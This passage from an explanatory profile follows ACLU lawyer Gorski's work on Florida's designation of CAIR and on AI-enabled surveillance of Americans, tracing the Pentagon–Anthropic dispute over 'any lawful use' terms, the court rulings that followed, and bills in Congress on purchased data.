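- They had not shown that designation was a criminal punishment, which would have required the protections of a criminal trial.
- They had not established that the law unconstitutionally restricted their freedom of association, or that it was a "prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before it happens.

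Winsor made an exception for legal services. He found that making it a crime to give the groups legal advice probably violated the First Amendment, because the state had "no meaningful interest" in denying them lawyers, and he barred prosecutors from enforcing the penalties for providing legal services to the two groups. The state also promised not to prosecute people for good-faith work on the two lawsuits or for complying with other laws.

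The designations took effect on November 5, and CAIR-Florida shut down. Gorski, one of CAIR's lawyers, called the ruling "deeply disappointing" and said it "upholds state officials' sweeping power to punish American organizations". She slightly overstated the ruling, which settled only what happens while the case continues. The court has not yet decided CAIR's claim that officials were retaliating against its speech, because the groups did not ask for early relief on it.

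The CAIR groups appealed at once. On November 10, Winsor refused to suspend the designations during the appeal, and the groups asked the Eleventh Circuit to do so the same day. Both sides had finished their written arguments on that request by November 25, according to the docket on the ACLU's page *CAIR-Foundation, Inc and CAIR Florida, Inc. v. DeSantis et al*, which listed no decision as of December 1. The Knight Institute and another free-speech group supported the request, comparing the case to Alabama's campaign against the NAACP, the Black civil rights organization. Alabama kept the NAACP out of the state for eight years before the Supreme Court vindicated its rights, so even a final victory for CAIR could come long after its Florida office has closed.

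## What does she argue about AI surveillance, and how has the argument fared?

Gorski argues that surveillance law already lets the government collect too much about Americans, and that AI will let it use far more of what it collects. Her colleagues took up the subject first, leading the ACLU's 2021 request for records on how intelligence agencies use AI and its 2024 lawsuit on the same subject. She wrote about it in March 2026, after a public dispute between the Defense Department and one of its AI suppliers.

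### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The supplier was Anthropic, an AI company whose main product is the language model Claude. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department still gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

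That fall, the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language, and on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use a wartime production law to make it supply Claude without limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on February 26.

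The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The formal designation, dated March 3, declared Anthropic's products a danger to the department's systems and excluded them from its national security work. Because Hegseth relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing, the company challenged the designation in two courts on March 9.

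Gorski's first contribution appeared in the Guardian that same day. *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it* (Gorski and Toomey, 2026) called the quarrel "a fight for the future of American privacy." A week later she filed an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It accompanied the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (ACLU and CDT, 2026). CDT is the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit. Seven lawyers signed the brief, with Gorski first, so the argument is not hers alone. The brief covers only surveillance and sets autonomous weapons aside in a footnote.

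### What agencies buy and what AI adds

The argument starts with data brokers, companies that gather personal information from apps, websites, credit bureaus and public records and sell it. Federal agencies are large customers. The evidence that they buy this data is strong because much of it comes from the agencies themselves. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a January 2021 memo that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the American data in a separate database, which its staff could search with internal approval but no court order. The NSA and other parts of the Defense Department bought "netflow" records, which can reveal the websites a person visits. Military customers also got location data from X-Mode, a company that paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and a Muslim prayer app.

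The documents about the military date from 2020 to early 2024, so they do not show how much it buys now. Gorski and Toomey pointed to a more recent New York Times report that the Pentagon wanted to use AI on "unclassified, commercial bulk data on Americans," such as locations and browsing records. They treated the report as confirmation, which is a little strong for a newspaper's account of private negotiations, but the report fits what the agencies had already admitted.

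The second step is what AI does with the data. ACLU and CDT give the example of an agency that buys the movements of thousands of phones with no names or numbers attached. Suppose one phone is at a house overnight and at a school on weekdays. Property records name the owners of the house, and the school's website lists a teacher with the same surname. The agency now knows whose phone it probably is, and the rest of the trail shows when the teacher went to a clinic, a mosque or a union meeting. A patient analyst could do this for one phone. ACLU and CDT claim in the brief that AI can do it for all of them, faster than any person, and can add browsing records and social media posts to each trail.

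The lawyers cite no test of an AI system doing this. The claim is still plausible, because people can already do each step, and the labor required protected most phone owners. Ordinary software can match addresses, but language models can also read posts, web pages and other material with no fixed format and connect it to a table of coordinates. The lawyers cite the Baltimore ruling to support the point that a few locations can identify a person. The name still has to come from other records, and AI would speed up the search for it.

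AI can also misidentify people. The brief mentions at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on mistaken face recognition matches. Anthropic raised a related worry with the department, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. So the lawyers object to AI surveillance both when it works and when it fails. These objections call for different remedies, because better software would reduce the errors but make accurate surveillance more intrusive.

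### Whether existing law would stop it

No federal statute clearly forbids the purchases. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for certain data, but only when they demand it from companies that provide communications or computing services, which data brokers do not. The Defense Department also maintains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not cover purchases.

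Agency policies add little protection. A 2016 department manual lets staff deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans, including anything on sale to the public, if they reasonably believe a department function requires it. A 2024 framework requires intelligence agencies to limit their collection of sensitive data, but only as far as is feasible and their mission allows.

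Some experts think the danger is less immediate. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (The Hill, 2026) quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's tools for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. He may be right about the Pentagon's intentions, and Gorski and her colleagues offered no evidence of a program to watch the whole population. But the legal restrictions mostly apply when the government intercepts messages or forces a company to hand over records. An agency could build detailed profiles of many Americans from purchased data without breaking them, and its officials might not call the result surveillance. Daniels was more concerned about AI's ability to combine data.

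Purchased location data reveals much the same things as the phone company records that *Carpenter* protected under the Fourth Amendment. But according to the ACLU and CDT, the Defense Intelligence Agency regards *Carpenter* as a "narrow" decision that does not address purchases or national security. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, has described other ways around the decision. One is that a broker can consent to the sale without the agreement of the person whose movements the data records.

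This is the least certain step, and the lawyers were careful to say only that the executive branch disputes how far *Carpenter* reaches, not that the decision already bans the purchases. The agencies have a real argument, because the *Carpenter* majority limited its own decision. It is also awkward to argue that the government may not buy data that any company can buy. The reply is that a person's movements are just as revealing whether an agency demands the data or buys it, and that private buyers cannot arrest or deport anyone.

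Two months before Gorski filed the brief, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Chatrie v. United States*, a related case in which police investigating a robbery in Virginia used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been near the scene. A ruling can strengthen or weaken the comparison with *Carpenter*, but it does not settle whether an agency needs a warrant to buy location data, because the police in *Chatrie* had a warrant and did not buy the data.

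### Who decides what is lawful

The last step in the argument draws on Gorski's years of suing the NSA. ACLU and CDT argue that even where a law seems to apply, executive branch lawyers often decide in secret what it permits. For nearly a decade, the NSA collected records of almost every phone call in the United States under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The government reasoned that some small fraction of them might become useful later. After September 11, government lawyers also secretly approved warrantless wiretapping and the CIA's torture program. People who challenge surveillance in civil court then face the standing requirement and the state secrets privilege, and the brief cites *Wikimedia* as an example.

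The history supports her, though the government did eventually correct itself. In 2015 an appeals court ruled against the phone records program in a suit by the ACLU, and Congress ended the program that year, but only after Edward Snowden had leaked its existence. The same history also raises a problem for her remedy, because if officials can stretch a word like "relevant", they can stretch the words of a new statute. A plain ban on certain purchases would be harder to stretch, but officials would still be the first to interpret it, probably in secret.

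The government's case starts from a different worry, that a private company might control military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." One of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the department call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception to the limits. That would seriously hamper an officer in the middle of an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the point more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

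Gorski and Toomey did not want Anthropic to set the rules either, and wrote that "our rights shouldn't rise or fall with the whims of one CEO." But while Hegseth wanted the executive branch to decide within existing law, they wanted Congress to change the law.

Contracts are a weak safeguard. According to the San Francisco order, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the department and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Those limits may also have been narrower than they sounded. In a footnote to the brief, Gorski and her colleagues cited reporting that Anthropic had not objected to the use of its tools on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, possibly including Section 702 data. Anthropic may therefore not have counted the analysis of Americans' messages to foreigners, the subject of Gorski's longest case, as mass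 domestic surveillance. The lawyers wrote that this raised "important questions" about the company's red lines, though they otherwise praised it in the brief.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows the same weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, reached it after Anthropic's talks failed, and in early March said it was adding language to protect the civil liberties of US citizens and permanent residents. Gorski and Toomey welcomed the change but called the new language "riddled with loopholes." They did not identify the loopholes, so the criticism is hard to assess. The brief gives some idea of what they look for. Several existing rules restrict only the "intentional" collection of Americans' data, and agencies have bought or intercepted huge mixed datasets, said they were targeting foreigners, and kept the Americans' data. Gorski and Toomey's broader objection is that the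 two parties can change a contract at any time without telling the public, whatever its wording.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic won in San Francisco, where Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. On August 27 she ruled that the measures violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and that the designation violated the statute it was based on.

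Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The whole official case for the designation was a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decision. In it, the department warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the company presented undisputed evidence that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it. The department then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Yet the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

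The D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under the other statute and took the opposite view. On April 8 it accepted Gorski's brief but, in the same order, refused the emergency relief the brief supported, giving more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under the statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk.

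On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

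Neither case tested whether AI surveillance is lawful. Anthropic's claims were about how the government had treated the company, and a judge could accept or reject all of them without deciding whether an agency may use Claude to analyze purchased phone data. Lin came closest to Gorski's subject when she held that the proper limits on the government's use of advanced AI are a matter of public concern, which gave Anthropic's statements strong protection. The same point had appeared in the brief to the other court, which ruled against the company.

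Both rulings also leave the Pentagon free to insist on "any lawful use." Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, so a company that wants stricter terms can lose the contract even if the government may not punish it further. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had supported Anthropic in court, but it said in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Lin's decision did little about the "bigger problem," the lack of privacy safeguards from Congress.

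### What Congress has done

Gorski and Toomey asked Congress to start with the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bipartisan bill to stop agencies from purchasing information when getting it any other way would require a warrant. The House passed a version in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not vote on it. The bill had not become law when Gorski and Toomey wrote in March 2026, and in September EFF was still accusing Congress of having "abdicated its responsibility" to protect privacy by statute.

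The bill would deal with only part of the problem they describe. It targets purchases, but the brief also lists social media posts, Section 702 data and messages collected abroad under Executive Order 12333 as material for AI. For these they wanted separate rules for the AI tools themselves, to prevent warrantless invasions of privacy and protect free speech and association, but they did not say what the rules would be. A workable law would have to define which kinds of analysis need a warrant, which is harder than banning a purchase.

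Others took up the cause that spring. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to limit the Defense Department's use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Verge's *Senate Democrats are trying to ‘codify’ Anthropic’s red lines*. Axios reported in *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) that Senator Adam Schiff was drafting another and considering attaching it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In April, Scott (2026) urged Congress in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* to close the gaps on both purchased data and Section 702 before renewing the surveillance law. Congress let Section 702 lapse in June without closing either gap.
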